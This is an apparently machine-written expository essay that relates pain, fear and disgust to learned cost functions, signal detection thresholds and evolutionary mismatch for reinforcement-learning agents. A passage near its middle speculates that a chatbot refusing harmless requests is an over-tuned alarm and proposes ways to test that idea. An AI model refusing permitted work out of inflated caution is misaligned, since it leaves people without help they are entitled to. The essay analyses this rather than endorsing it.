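# What pain, fear and disgust suggest about learned cost functions for AI agents

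## Pain, fear and disgust as signals of cost, and cost functions in machine learning

Pain, fear and disgust are aversive internal signals, which animals act to reduce or avoid. Biologists explain them as evolved proxies for threats to survival and reproduction, such as injury, predators and infection. All three can occur when there is no such threat. Pain can last for years after a wound has healed, a person can panic at a harmless spider, and people can gag at safe food.

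Engineers often train an artificial agent by giving it a number after each step that rates how well or badly things are going. The machine learning counterpart to pain, fear and disgust is a cost function, a rule that assigns a number to how bad a state or action is, which the agent tries to keep low. A person usually writes this rule, but a second, slower training process can also produce it by trying many candidate rules and keeping the ones from which agents learn to do well. A cost function produced this way has an origin somewhat like pain's, so it may also go wrong in some of the ways pain does.

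### Why animals have signals in place of knowledge

Biological fitness means reproductive success, or roughly how many descendants an organism leaves. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why humans don't just care about descendants and work out everything else from that aim. They show that this single aim would be best for an agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world. Real animals lack that understanding, and selection cannot easily supply it. Mutation can make a taste for carrots slightly stronger or weaker, and the animals whose taste happens to suit their bodies leave more offspring. Producing a brain with inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its role in healthy births would take trial and error in a vastly larger space of possible designs.

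Animals cannot gain the missing knowledge by counting their descendants either. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. They credit the economist Arthur Robson with the general point that a creature that learned only from its number of descendants would have far too small a sample. Learning about harm is even harder, because an animal that dies cannot use what it learned.

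Selection can attach feelings to fitness proxies, which are things an organism can sense that went along with reproductive success in its ancestors' surroundings. Samuelson and Swinkels model this with an agent that can accept or reject an option, such as a meal that a jealous rival guards. Accepting changes the agent's true probability of success by $\Delta$, which the agent doesn't know and estimates as $\delta$. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of accepting has its own utility, $y$. The agent accepts when $y + \delta > 0$, whereas selection favours accepting when $\Delta > 0$. If the agent's estimates are perfect, the best $y$ is zero, so the act needs no feeling of its own. Otherwise, the best $y$ is almost always nonzero.

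Suppose an animal always overrates the benefit of drinking from a stagnant pool by 0.02 because it knows nothing about parasites. Making the drink slightly unpleasant, with $y = -0.02$, corrects the error exactly without the animal having to learn about parasites. But real errors vary from case to case, and no single $y$ can correct them all. A small change in $y$ only alters decisions in which the agent was nearly indifferent, so the best $y$ is the one that is right on average across those decisions. It will still be wrong in many individual cases.

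### Pain, fear and disgust

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of stimuli that damage tissue or threaten to. Nerve endings called nociceptors respond to things like strong heat or pressure. Pain is the experience that may follow. Williams (2023), in *Pain*, reports that pain in humans is defined as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. This definition allows for pain without any damage.

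Nociception can also occur without pain. A person sitting in a chair shifts position every so often, before anything hurts. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, describe prompting these small movements as part of the pain system's function. People born without the capacity for pain lack the motivation to make them, and pressure, poor blood supply, burns and knocks damage their skin and joints. The damage accumulates and leads to deformity, trouble moving and early death.

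Researchers have to infer pain in other animals from behaviour, and Williams notes that no biomarker separates it from fear or sickness. She describes an experiment that tested whether the signal helps squid survive. Experimenters removed part of one arm from some of the squid, with or without anaesthetic, and then exposed the animals to predatory fish. The fish targeted the injured squid first. Injury without anaesthetic had made the nervous system more responsive, a change known as sensitisation. The sensitised squid started their defences earlier and survived better than squid with the same injury but no sensitisation.

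Animals can learn to fear harmless things. In the standard laboratory procedure, fear conditioning, a rat hears a tone (the cue) and then gets a mild shock to its feet (the harmful event). After a few pairings, the rat freezes at the tone alone. If the tone then sounds repeatedly without a shock, the freezing fades, which psychologists call extinction. The fear also tends to spread to similar tones. This is an example of generalisation, in which a response learned in training extends to new cases. The rat has to learn to fear the tone, but it inherits both the painfulness of shocks and a capacity to learn what comes before them.

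Some fears need less learning than others. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that evolution is likely to make people especially fearful of dangers they cannot safely learn about from experience, such as cliffs, where the first fall may be fatal. The same model implies that evolution need not instill a fear of dangers that an animal can work out from other signals. For example, if burns hurt and the animal can connect burns with fire, an inborn fear of fire adds little.

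Disgust keeps people away from likely sources of infection, such as faeces, vomit and rotting meat, and follows its own rules about contact and contamination. Someone who smells spoiled milk recoils and pours it away, even if they have never heard of bacteria.

Pain, fear and disgust can each err in two ways. A false alarm is a response when there is no danger, and a miss is a failure to respond when there is. Chronic pain and phobias are familiar examples of false alarms. In people born unable to feel pain, misses occur throughout life.

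### Rewards, costs and values

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent is in some state, which is its situation as far as it can detect it. It takes an action, enters a new state and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so a cost of 1 is a reward of −1, and theoretical results about rewards also apply to costs.

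The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less. The equivalent for costs is a cost predictor, an estimate of the cost still to come. Many algorithms learn such an estimate by nudging it, after every step, towards what has just happened:

$$C(s) \leftarrow C(s) + \alpha\,[\,c + \gamma\, C(s') - C(s)\,]$$

Here $C(s)$ is the predicted cost from state $s$, $c$ is the cost just received, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later costs.

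Suppose the shock to the rat has a cost of 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and no further cost follows the shock. Over three pairings, the predicted cost at the tone rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If the tone then sounds three times without the shock, the prediction falls to about 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11. This is a crude model of conditioning and extinction. For example, extinguished fears often return in real animals, and nothing in the formula corresponds to that. But the model does separate two easily confused quantities: the predicted cost, which changes with experience, and the cost of a shock, which stays at 1.

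Reinforcement learning theory does not explain where rewards come from. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) lists this as a limitation and gives the usual answer that engineers supply the rewards in machines and evolution supplies them in animals. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes textbook diagrams as seriously misleading for animals because they show reward arriving from the outside world. A stove gives off heat, and the animal's nervous system turns the heat into pain. The paper therefore divides the environment into an external part and an internal part, which includes the body, and places the source of all reward in the internal part. On this view, the reward function is part of the organism's design, and one can ask whether a different reward function would have served the organism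 better.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh and his co-authors turned that question into a precise one. Take an agent $A$ with some fixed way of learning, a set $\mathcal{R}_A$ of candidate reward functions, and a distribution $P$ of environments the agent might find itself in. Give the agent a reward function $r$, put it in an environment $E$ and let it live out its life there, learning as it goes. Everything it observes and does makes up a history, $h$. A fitness function $F$ gives the whole history a score. In the notation of a follow-up paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the optimal reward function is

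$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle}\,[\,F(h)\,]$$

The best signal $r$ is the one that gives the highest expected fitness $F$ when the agent learns from it. The agent tries to maximise $r$ and does not need access to $F$.

The formula contains one search inside another, which *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the outer and inner loops. The outer loop, which in animals is evolution, slowly sets the reward function. The inner loop is the learning within one lifetime. Singh and his co-authors expected the reward function to capture whatever stays the same across environments, and the values an agent learns in one environment to capture whatever is peculiar to it. A meta-learned cost signal is a cost function that an outer loop sets according to how well agents do after learning from it.

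Researchers still use this formulation. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has nearly the same equation, with a fitness function that a human operator can specify. *Habitats* (2026) evolves a population of reward programs, each paired with a policy trained on it.

Setting $r$ equal to $F$ would work for an agent with unlimited time, an unchanging world, and a learning method sure to converge on the best policy. Problems arise when the agent's life is short or its ability to learn is limited.

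Singh, Lewis and Barto's first experiment is a small example in which a cost signal emerged. The world is a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. These locations differ between environments but stay fixed during an agent's lifetime. The agent's fitness goes up by one each time it eats, and drinking adds nothing to fitness. However, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and gave every agent a lifetime of 75,000 steps in which to learn.

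The best reward function gave large positive rewards for the rare moments just after eating, −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The difference of 0.04 amounts to a penalty on thirst, although thirst appears nowhere in the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included some such penalty. The penalty probably speeds up learning by giving the agent some immediate feedback. Without it, the agent has to discover through a long chain of steps that drinking now allows eating later.

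Performance depended heavily on the size of the penalty, peaking at about 0.04 and falling on either side. Under some of the other reward functions, agents stayed hydrated but spent so much time drinking that they had too little left for eating. Thirst in these agents looked rather like thirst in animals, which is unpleasant and has no direct value for reproduction, but is useful because of the behavior it causes and harmful in excess.

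The follow-up paper shows how much $r^*$ and $F$ can differ when the learner cannot observe everything relevant to its task. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors and can see a worm only when standing on it. The bird's planning model uses only its current observation, so it cannot keep track of which corridors it has already checked. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward signal, which put most of its weight on doing things the bird had not done recently, the bird ate 408.7.

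Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning at all, the bird acted at random, and no signal could help. With eight steps or more, it could foresee a meal from anywhere in the grid, and the plain reward for eating was already the best available. The special signal helped only at planning depths in between. They conjecture that, in general, the benefit of a signal that differs from the designer's goal fades as the agent's limits disappear.

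These experiments use toy worlds. In the thirst experiment, the researchers could try every candidate on a coarse list, which would be infeasible for a large system. The experiments do show that the best signal can differ from the goal, and that the difference depends on both the learner and its environment. An "optimal" signal does at least as well as a reward for fitness alone, provided that reward is among the candidates, but only on average over the environments in $P$. This guarantee does not apply under distribution shift, when the agent later encounters an environment unlike those in $P$.

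### Matching the parts

The two vocabularies line up as follows.

| Role | In an animal | In an artificial agent | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts in the end | Fitness | The designer's objective, $F$ | For an animal, the facts of survival and reproduction; for an agent, the designer's choice |
| The signal of harm | Innate pain | Meta-learned cost signal | The outer loop: selection over generations, or meta-training over many runs |
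| The forecast of harm | Conditioned fear | Cost predictor | The inner loop: learning within one life or run |
| What the creature does | Behaviour | Policy | Mostly the inner loop, under the influence of the signal and the forecast |

Disgust and inborn fears belong with innate pain to the extent that they are innate, and with conditioned fear to the extent that they are learned.

The signal of harm and the forecast of harm are easy to confuse because both are unpleasant, both drive avoidance, and in an artificial agent both may be trained neural networks. The terminology adds to the confusion. Engineers call a learned predictor of this kind a critic, but they have also used "critic" for the source of the rewards themselves, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two senses.

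A false alarm can come from either the forecast or the signal, and the remedies differ. A man who was bitten once and now panics at every dog has a wrong forecast. The dogs he meets don't bite, so his fear should fade if he spends enough time around them. The fault is in the signal when a woman's nerves have stayed sensitised since an injury, so that a light touch on the healed skin hurts. She correctly expects the touch to hurt, and more touching by itself gives her no reason to expect anything else.

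The same goes for an agent. If its meta-learned cost signal assigns a cost to something harmless, a good cost predictor will learn to predict that cost. Further training in the inner loop will only make the agent better at avoiding the harmless thing, so somebody has to change the signal. If the signal is correct but the predictor is out of date, more experience may be enough to correct the predictor, as long as the agent encounters what it has been avoiding.

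To test whether a machine's needless avoidance comes from its cost signal or from its learned predictor and policy, one can erase the predictor and policy, keep the cost signal, and let the agent learn again in safe surroundings. If the avoidance returns, the signal is the likely cause. The experiments in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) include this kind of reset. Each lifetime starts with a new, randomly initialised agent, and only the learned reward function carries over. The paper describes the knowledge in a reward function as knowledge of "what" to strive for, and the knowledge in a policy as knowledge of "how" to behave. Knowledge in a reward function affects behaviour more slowly because the agent must first learn from the rewards.

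The table simplifies the biology. Innate pain does not stay fixed for life, as the sensitised squid show. The reward function of Zheng and colleagues isn't fixed in that sense either, because it takes the agent's whole history as input, so the same state can earn a different reward early and late in life. In this comparison, a signal is innate if the outer loop sets the rule by which it responds, including any rule for how it changes with experience. Hamidi and Deacon discuss theories that would blur the line between innate and learned signals further, in which something like natural selection operates inside a single brain, perhaps even on reward functions, though they admit that the mechanisms are hypothetical.

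In people, expecting pain can change the pain signal itself. Williams describes how the brain can amplify or damp incoming pain according to attention, emotion and past experience, and how people who expect a movement to hurt tend to avoid it and may feel more pain when they make it. Chronic pain may therefore involve a faulty signal and a faulty prediction that sustain each other. A standard reinforcement learning agent has no direct equivalent, because its prediction of a cost does not affect the cost itself.

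There are several views on what the misfires of pain, fear and disgust imply for agents that learn from a meta-learned cost signal. One is that many misfires are to be expected even from a well-set alarm, which will often go off for nothing when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Nesse and Schulkin call this the smoke detector principle. Another is that the signals misfire because they now operate in surroundings that don't match the dangers that shaped them. A third is that avoidance cuts the animal or agent off from the experience that would correct the alarm, much as Williams suggests that inactivity may prolong chronic pain. Some people draw a more constructive lesson and propose giving agents a pain-like signal separate from the ordinary reward. Sceptics reply that evolution and the training of machines differ in so many ways that the comparison settles very little.

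## The view that false alarms are the price of a well-set alarm

Doctors routinely use drugs to block pain, fever, coughing and anxiety, and most of their patients come to no harm. Randolph Nesse, a researcher in evolutionary medicine, wondered why natural selection made these defences so easy to set off if the body can so often do without them. He recalls puzzling over this for several years before he turned to signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. His calculations, which he could not believe at first, showed that when a defence burdens the body little and the danger is grave, false alarms should far outnumber responses to real threats.

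This is the reasoning behind the smoke detector principle. People put up with a detector that goes off over burnt toast because a less sensitive one might miss a fire.

### When a response is worth its cost

Some defences, such as vomiting or a panicked flight, happen either fully or not at all. For these, Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, gives the rule that an ideal mechanism responds whenever

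$$C_D < \sum p_H\, C_H^{\text{without}} - \sum p_H\, C_H^{\text{with}}$$

Here $C_D$ is the cost of the defence, and each possible harm has a probability $p_H$ and a cost $C_H$. The first sum is the expected harm without the defence, and the second is the expected harm with it, so the right-hand side is the expected harm that the defence prevents. If only one harm is possible and the defence fully prevents it, the rule simplifies to $p_H > C_D / C_H$.

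Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers an animal that hears a noise and may need to flee from a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms, but this is true only for noises exactly at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so fewer than 99% of all flights will be false alarms, though the share can still be very high.

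Pain and fever come in degrees, and the best level is the one that minimises the combined harm from the defence and from whatever it fails to prevent. No body hits that level exactly. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, points out that if too little defence is much worse than too much, selection should favour somewhat more than the best level. But a very high fever can cause seizures, and severe diarrhoea can kill through fluid loss, so in those cases too little defence is the safer error.

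### A worked example

Suppose that danger is present in 1% of encounters, that a response costs 1 and prevents all harm, and that unprevented harm costs 100. The animal cannot perceive the danger directly. It perceives a signal of varying strength, such as the loudness of a rustle. In safe encounters the strengths follow a normal distribution, and in dangerous ones they follow a distribution of the same shape centred two standard deviations higher. The two overlap, so any threshold will produce mistakes. The threshold with the lowest total cost is to respond to a signal of strength $x$ when

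$$\frac{f(x \mid \text{danger})}{f(x \mid \text{safety})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_D}{C_H - C_D}$$

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely such a signal is in danger than in safety. On the right, $p$ is the share of encounters that are dangerous. The denominator is $C_H - C_D$ because responding to a real danger avoids the harm $C_H$ but still incurs $C_D$. With these numbers the right-hand side is 99 × 1/99, or 1, so any signal that is more likely in danger than in safety justifies a response. This puts the threshold midway between the two averages.

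The table gives the results for 10,000 encounters, 100 of them dangerous. The middle row uses the best threshold. The other rows use thresholds set as if the harm were ten times smaller or ten times larger than it is.

| Threshold set as if harm cost | Hits | Misses | False alarms | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 58 | 138 | 5,970 |
| 100 (correct) | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 3,240 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 2 | 5,563 | 5,820 |

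About 95% of the alarms from the best threshold are false. Switching to the threshold in the top row would eliminate more than nine in ten of these false alarms, but it would add 42 missed dangers at 100 each, and the total cost would nearly double. The best threshold is still much better than the one in the top row, even though it makes about eight times as many mistakes, counting both false alarms and missed dangers.

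The number of false alarms is therefore not enough to tell whether an alarm, or a cost function, is well calibrated. If the harm actually cost only 10, the threshold in the middle row would produce the same hits, misses and false alarms, but the total cost would be about 1,810. An animal that never responded would have a total cost of only 1,000. Whether 1,571 false alarms are worth accepting depends on the cost of a miss, which the count doesn't include.

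Sharper senses reduce false alarms, but most responses can still be false alarms. Nesse works through a case in which 10% of cues come from real danger and the danger does 1,000 times as much harm as the defence. When signal and noise are two standard deviations apart, 89% of responses are false alarms. At four standard deviations, which is a very clear signal, 65% still are.

### Error management

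Psychologists have extended the argument from bodily defences to beliefs. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) sets out error management theory, which holds that if one kind of error was reliably more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. In the paper's example, an animal sees something long and thin in the grass, in a place with nine sticks to every snake. If retreating from a stick does the animal 1 unit of harm and overlooking a snake does 50, it should treat the object as a snake even when a stick would be over five times as likely as a snake to look that way. If snakes are rare and barely dangerous, the animal should instead be biased towards assuming the object is a stick, and should require strong evidence of a snake before it retreats.

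Hearing seems to have a bias of this kind. When a sound grows louder, as it does when its source approaches, people judge it to be closer than an equally distant sound that is fading. Getting ready too early for an approaching object does little harm, but getting ready too late may do a great deal.

A pedestrian who shows this kind of caution may look both ways on an empty road because she overestimates the traffic. She may also estimate the traffic correctly and look anyway, because being hit would be so bad. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, call looking despite a correct estimate a cautious-action policy, and ask why evolution would produce biased estimates instead. They answer that brains are poor at tracking how likely outcomes are and how bad they would be. A built-in bias may be faster or use fewer resources than the full calculation, or it may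 be easier to evolve from existing brains.

### Disgust as a cautious alarm

Disgust fits the principle better than almost any other defence, because the danger is invisible. In *Disgust*, Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues (2013) propose that, because people cannot see bacteria, the mind uses cues such as smell, colour and sliminess to estimate how likely something is to carry pathogens. It then weighs this risk against the possible benefits of contact, such as a meal or sex, and the result, which they call the expected value of contact, sets the strength of the disgust. Since missing a pathogen can lead to illness or even death, while a false alarm often means only turning down a snack, they expect people to act on quite ambiguous signs of infection.

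In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, the psychologist Paul Rozin and his collaborators Millman and Nemeroff found that disgust among Americans follows two principles that anthropologists had described in traditional magic. The rule of contagion is "once in contact, always in contact". People no longer want a drink that has briefly touched a dead cockroach, even if the cockroach was sterilised. The rule of similarity is that a thing is what it looks like, so people balk at chocolate shaped like dog faeces even though they know it is chocolate. According to *Head versus heart*, participants often laugh at themselves or almost apologise as they refuse.

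The sense of contagion does not depend on the amount of contaminant, and time and cleaning do little to reduce it. In *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water*, Rozin, Haddad and colleagues (2015) studied what this means for water recycling policy. They surveyed 2,680 people in train stations and other public places in five American metropolitan areas, and asked whether they would drink recycled water that was certified safe. About 13% said no, 38% were unsure and 49% said yes.

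Roughly 400 of the respondents also rated different kinds of water from 0 (totally unwilling to drink it) to 10. Tap water averaged 7.0. Sewage water that had been boiled, evaporated and condensed averaged 5.0, although it had been purified far more than tap water is. A mix of one part raw sewage to a thousand parts mountain spring water scored 3.1, lower than the 4.1 for undiluted sewage water after a standard three-stage treatment.

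Contagion is a reasonable rule for someone who knows nothing about microbes. Germs do pass by touch, a trace of them can be enough, and nobody can see whether washing has removed them. The rule goes wrong when people have good evidence that the danger has gone, because it responds so little to that evidence. The mistake does little harm to most individuals, who have other water to drink, but many people making it together do serious harm to a city short of water.

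Other false alarms harm the person who has them. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), intrusive thoughts drive people to repetitive acts. *Disgust-reduction evaluative conditioning (DREC) and brain stimulation* puts the disorder's lifetime prevalence at 2–3% and reports that nearly half of patients worry about dirt, germs and disease, mostly with excessive washing and cleaning. It describes this form of OCD as exaggerated disgust with a false contamination alarm. Sensitivity to disgust predicts contamination fears even after researchers control for general anxiety, according to *Obsessive–compulsive disorder—contamination fears, features, and treatment*.

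In signal detection terms, an alarm might go off too often because its threshold is too low or because it distinguishes danger from safety poorly. *Preliminary examination of disgust learning as a potential OCD endophenotype* reports an experiment that paired one of two cues, a food item, with vomit half of the time. During this learning phase, people with OCD gave both cues higher disgust ratings than their relatives and the control group did, but they distinguished between the cues about as well as the other groups. A lower threshold would produce roughly this pattern, although the groups did not differ before the learning phase or after extinction, so the threshold can't have been low throughout.

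Strong beliefs about contagion seem a less likely explanation than they once did. In the usual test, an experimenter touches a clean pencil to something dirty, then touches a second pencil to the first, and so on, while the participant rates how contaminated each pencil is. An early experiment found that people with OCD thought the contamination carried further along the chain. But *Preliminary Examination of Sympathetic Magic as a Psychological Endophenotype for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* compared 30 people with OCD, 26 of their close relatives and 25 healthy controls, and found no significant difference in how quickly their ratings fell from one pencil to the next.

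Rothkegel, Reinoso Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Disgust, Contagion Beliefs, and Contamination-Related Obsessive-Compulsive Symptoms*, gave a nine-pencil version to 276 hospital workers and students. Hospital workers, medical or not, held the strongest beliefs about contagion, though Rothkegel and colleagues had expected medical staff to hold the weakest. Yet hospital workers reported less concern about contamination than psychology students did. Stronger beliefs went with more symptoms in every other group, but not among medical staff. The study used questionnaires at a single point in time, and squeamish people may avoid hospital work. Still, it appears that someone can think contamination spreads very easily and not be troubled by it. The strength of the response need not match the estimate of danger, much as with the careful pedestrian.

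*Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals* notes that researchers have studied disgust almost exclusively in humans, so the case for disgust as an evolved alarm relies heavily on human evidence. The best-known similar response in animals is learned food aversion. An animal that falls ill once after eating something may avoid that food for a very long time, even if the illness came hours later. Many of the foods it avoids will have been harmless.

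### Whether the principle explains too much

Even if false alarms are normal, a given amount of fear or revulsion may still be excessive. The formula can be used to justify almost any threshold if we assume that a miss does enough harm. Nesse admits that he could find no data on the distributions of signals and noise that biological defences face. Without those data, nobody can calculate how often panic attacks or nausea ought to occur.

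We can use the principle to predict which way a threshold should move. Refusing food is more harmful to someone who is hungry, so hunger should weaken disgust at food that may have gone off. Tybur and colleagues make the same argument for sexual arousal and for kinship, and they cite an experiment in which people found a pathogen-related smell less disgusting when it came from a relative than from a stranger. Haselton and Nettle compare omnivores, which need to learn which foods are toxic, with vampire bats, which can't learn such aversions. Vampire bats drink only fresh blood from living hosts, so an aversion would protect them from very little. Evidence of this kind supports the claim that selection tuned these alarms to the harm caused by false alarms and misses, but it doesn't show that any given alarm is set at the right level.

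The principle can also give a reason against an alarm. Many towns forbid parking next to fire hydrants, although the chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. Nesse suspects that the lost parking outweighs the benefit, and that towns would be safer if they put in meters and gave the money to the fire department. Bodily alarms have drawbacks too, and an argument that treats them as negligible is incomplete. *The evolution of personality disorders* points out that an overactive alarm wastes energy, interferes with everything else an animal needs to do, and damages the body over time.

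This view explains ordinary jumpiness more easily than it explains disorders. A fixed threshold, however low, gives a steady rate of false alarms, whereas panic disorder often gets worse. Nesse explains this by arguing that the threshold itself adjusts. An animal that has just escaped a predator has learned that predators are about, so it makes sense for the next alarm to go off more easily. But a false alarm lowers the threshold just as a real attack would, so one panic attack makes another more likely, and the cycle can reinforce itself. *Disease from opposing forces in regulatory control* (Frank, 2023) makes a related argument that a fast trigger is prone to false signals and so needs strong brakes, and that a system built from two strong opposing forces is easily unbalanced.

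Both proposals are plausible, and both add something that is not in the cost ratio. Nesse and Schulkin likewise say that the smoke detector principle explains only part of excessive pain, and they use sensitisation to explain the rest. The principle explains why an alarm should be sensitive, but not why it becomes steadily more sensitive in someone who is perfectly safe.

### When the danger lasts

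*The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) shows that animals should sometimes be less jumpy where predators are more common, the opposite of what the standard theory predicts.

Trimmer and colleagues modelled an animal that must build up ten units of food reserves to breed. It burns one unit at each step and finds two if it forages. It dies if its reserves run out or if it forages while a predator is present. At every step it gets an uncertain signal of danger and either forages or hides. They calculated how strong the signal should be before the animal hides, to give it the best chance of reaching ten units. This threshold rose as predators became more common, from 5% of steps to 10% and then 20%.

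Hiding makes sense if the danger will soon pass. If the danger stays just as likely, hiding only postpones the risk, and the animal faces it again with less food in reserve. An animal that hid at every rustle in a dangerous place would starve. Where predators are rare, it can hide and still have plenty of safe chances to eat later.

The reversal depends on these assumptions. The usual result returns if hiding uses up no reserves, or if the level of danger changes quickly, which makes waiting worthwhile. When the model includes other causes of death that the animal can't influence, such as disease, the best threshold falls and then rises as predators become more common. Field and laboratory evidence is mixed. In one experiment that Trimmer and colleagues cite, cichlids that had lived with a high background risk responded less strongly to alarm cues than those from safer conditions.

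This corrects the theory on how the threshold should respond to the frequency of danger, but false alarms are still justified. Trimmer and colleagues give the payoffs for an animal with five units of reserves when predators are present 10% of the time. An unnecessary retreat lowers its chance of breeding from about 0.90 to 0.86, and a missed predator lowers it to zero. With these numbers, the threshold formula implies that the animal should hide from about a quarter of harmless signals, and that around 70% of its retreats will be false alarms.

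### A cost function trained on lopsided losses

Haselton and Nettle apply the same reasoning to devices that people build, which should also be set to favour the less harmful mistake. If a missed danger lowers an agent's outer-loop score by 100 and a needless retreat lowers it by 1, then on this view agents with the best-scoring meta-learned cost signal will avoid many harmless things, even when the outer loop has worked perfectly. A chatbot's refusal of a harmless request might be an example, if its training penalised dangerous answers much more heavily than needless refusals.

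The prediction can be tested by varying the agents' sensors and penalties. Agents that went through the same process with better sensors should produce fewer false alarms, as should agents penalized more for retreating. Agents penalized more for misses should produce more. If needless avoidance stays the same through all these changes, the larger penalty for misses probably isn't its cause.

The effect of making the training environment more dangerous is harder to predict, for the reason Trimmer and colleagues found. Agents usually make many decisions in a row, and retreating now can leave an agent with less time or energy later. An outer loop that scores whole lifetimes automatically includes this effect in the score, but an engineer who sets a penalty for each kind of mistake, one decision at a time, may overlook it.

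It also matters whether the caution comes from the agent's cost function or from its estimates of danger. An agent that estimates danger accurately and has a cost function that penalizes harm heavily can adjust when circumstances change. If the penalty for retreating becomes five times as large, for example, it can wait for a 5% chance of danger instead of 1% before it retreats. An agent whose training has inflated its estimates of danger may behave identically at first, but it lacks the accurate probabilities it needs to make that adjustment.

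Death and injury determine an animal's loss from a missed threat, but somebody has to choose that number for an agent. If the true loss is 100 and the designer enters 1,000, even an outer loop that works perfectly will produce the oversensitive alarm in the bottom row of the table, with its 5,563 false alarms. More training on the same losses won't reveal the mistake, because the alarm is optimal for those losses. To find it, the designer needs a separate estimate of the harm, which might come from letting agents ignore some of their alarms in a simulation and recording what happens to them.

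## The view that the signals track old dangers and fail in new surroundings

An alarm with the right threshold can become a bad one when the surroundings change, a problem evolutionary biologists call mismatch. Natural selection tunes a signal to correlations that held in the past, so the signal is a reliable proxy for fitness only while its triggers still predict harm. When they no longer do, an animal may keep avoiding something that has become harmless, or it may walk into a new danger that sets off none of its alarms.

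The smoke detector principle predicts many false alarms even in the surroundings that shaped an alarm. The mismatch view holds that the alarm worked well enough in those surroundings and began to fail when they changed or the animal left them.

### One stale cue and one new hazard

Suppose an animal has 1,000 encounters in an old environment and 1,000 in a new one, and always retreats when it hears a hiss. Retreating carries a penalty of 1 but prevents all harm, and being harmed carries a penalty of 100. In the old environment, the animal hears a hiss in 100 encounters, 20 of which are dangerous. In the new one, hisses are just as common but always harmless, perhaps because they come from a leaking pipe, and 20 of the 900 silent encounters involve a new hazard.

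| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Retreats | 100 | 100 |
| Real dangers avoided | 20 | 0 |
| False alarms | 80 | 100 |
| Misses | 0 | 20 |
| Total cost with the alarm | 100 | 2,100 |
| Total cost with no alarm | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The two environments are equally dangerous and the animal behaves identically in both, but its total cost is 21 times as high in the new one. Counting retreats alone would not reveal this difference. All the extra cost comes from the 20 misses, which better hearing would not prevent because the new hazard is silent. Switching the alarm off would save only 100. To avoid the other 2,000, the animal would need a way to detect the new hazard, or it would have to retreat from every encounter, at a total cost of 1,000.

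The same could happen to an artificial agent whose meta-learned cost signal came from training environments like the old one. Its needless retreats would be easy to spot, but the dangers it missed might not be, because its cost signal may stay at zero while the damage happens. To find those misses, an engineer would have to score the agent on the designer's objective in the new environment.

### Alarms that have outlived their dangers

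Fear of snakes and spiders is the standard example of a fear that tracks an old danger. Clinicians diagnose a specific phobia when an intense fear of one kind of object or situation lasts at least six months and interferes with ordinary life. *The efficacy of augmented reality exposure therapy* cites a survey of 22 countries in which 7.4% of people had a specific phobia at some point in their lives (9.8% of women and 4.9% of men). It also cites a study in which 3.5% of people currently had spider phobia. *Girls’ Stuff?* puts the prevalence of snake phobia at 2–3%.

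These figures are rough. *Ecosystem services provided by spiders*, a 2025 review, gives 3.8% for all animal fears. That is hard to reconcile with the other two numbers unless most people with one phobia also have the other. *Girls' Stuff?* cites a much higher estimate for animal phobias, about 12% of women and 3% of men.

The danger may also not have gone. The World Health Organization estimates that snakebites kill about 80,000 to 140,000 people a year, mostly in poor rural areas. A rice farmer in Bengal may be better off with a strong fear of snakes, though it is out of date for an office worker in Stockholm.

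It is unclear whether spiders were ever dangerous enough to shape human fear. *Do Spiders Ride on the Fear of Scorpions?* describes several lines of evidence that people have evolved ways to detect and avoid snakes, but calls the results for spiders mixed. In one experiment it cites, 53% of participants noticed and identified a spider they weren't looking for, compared with 10% for a housefly. In another, people found snakes faster than spiders when the search was hard. The paper's title suggests another explanation, that fear of scorpions has spread to a similar-looking animal.

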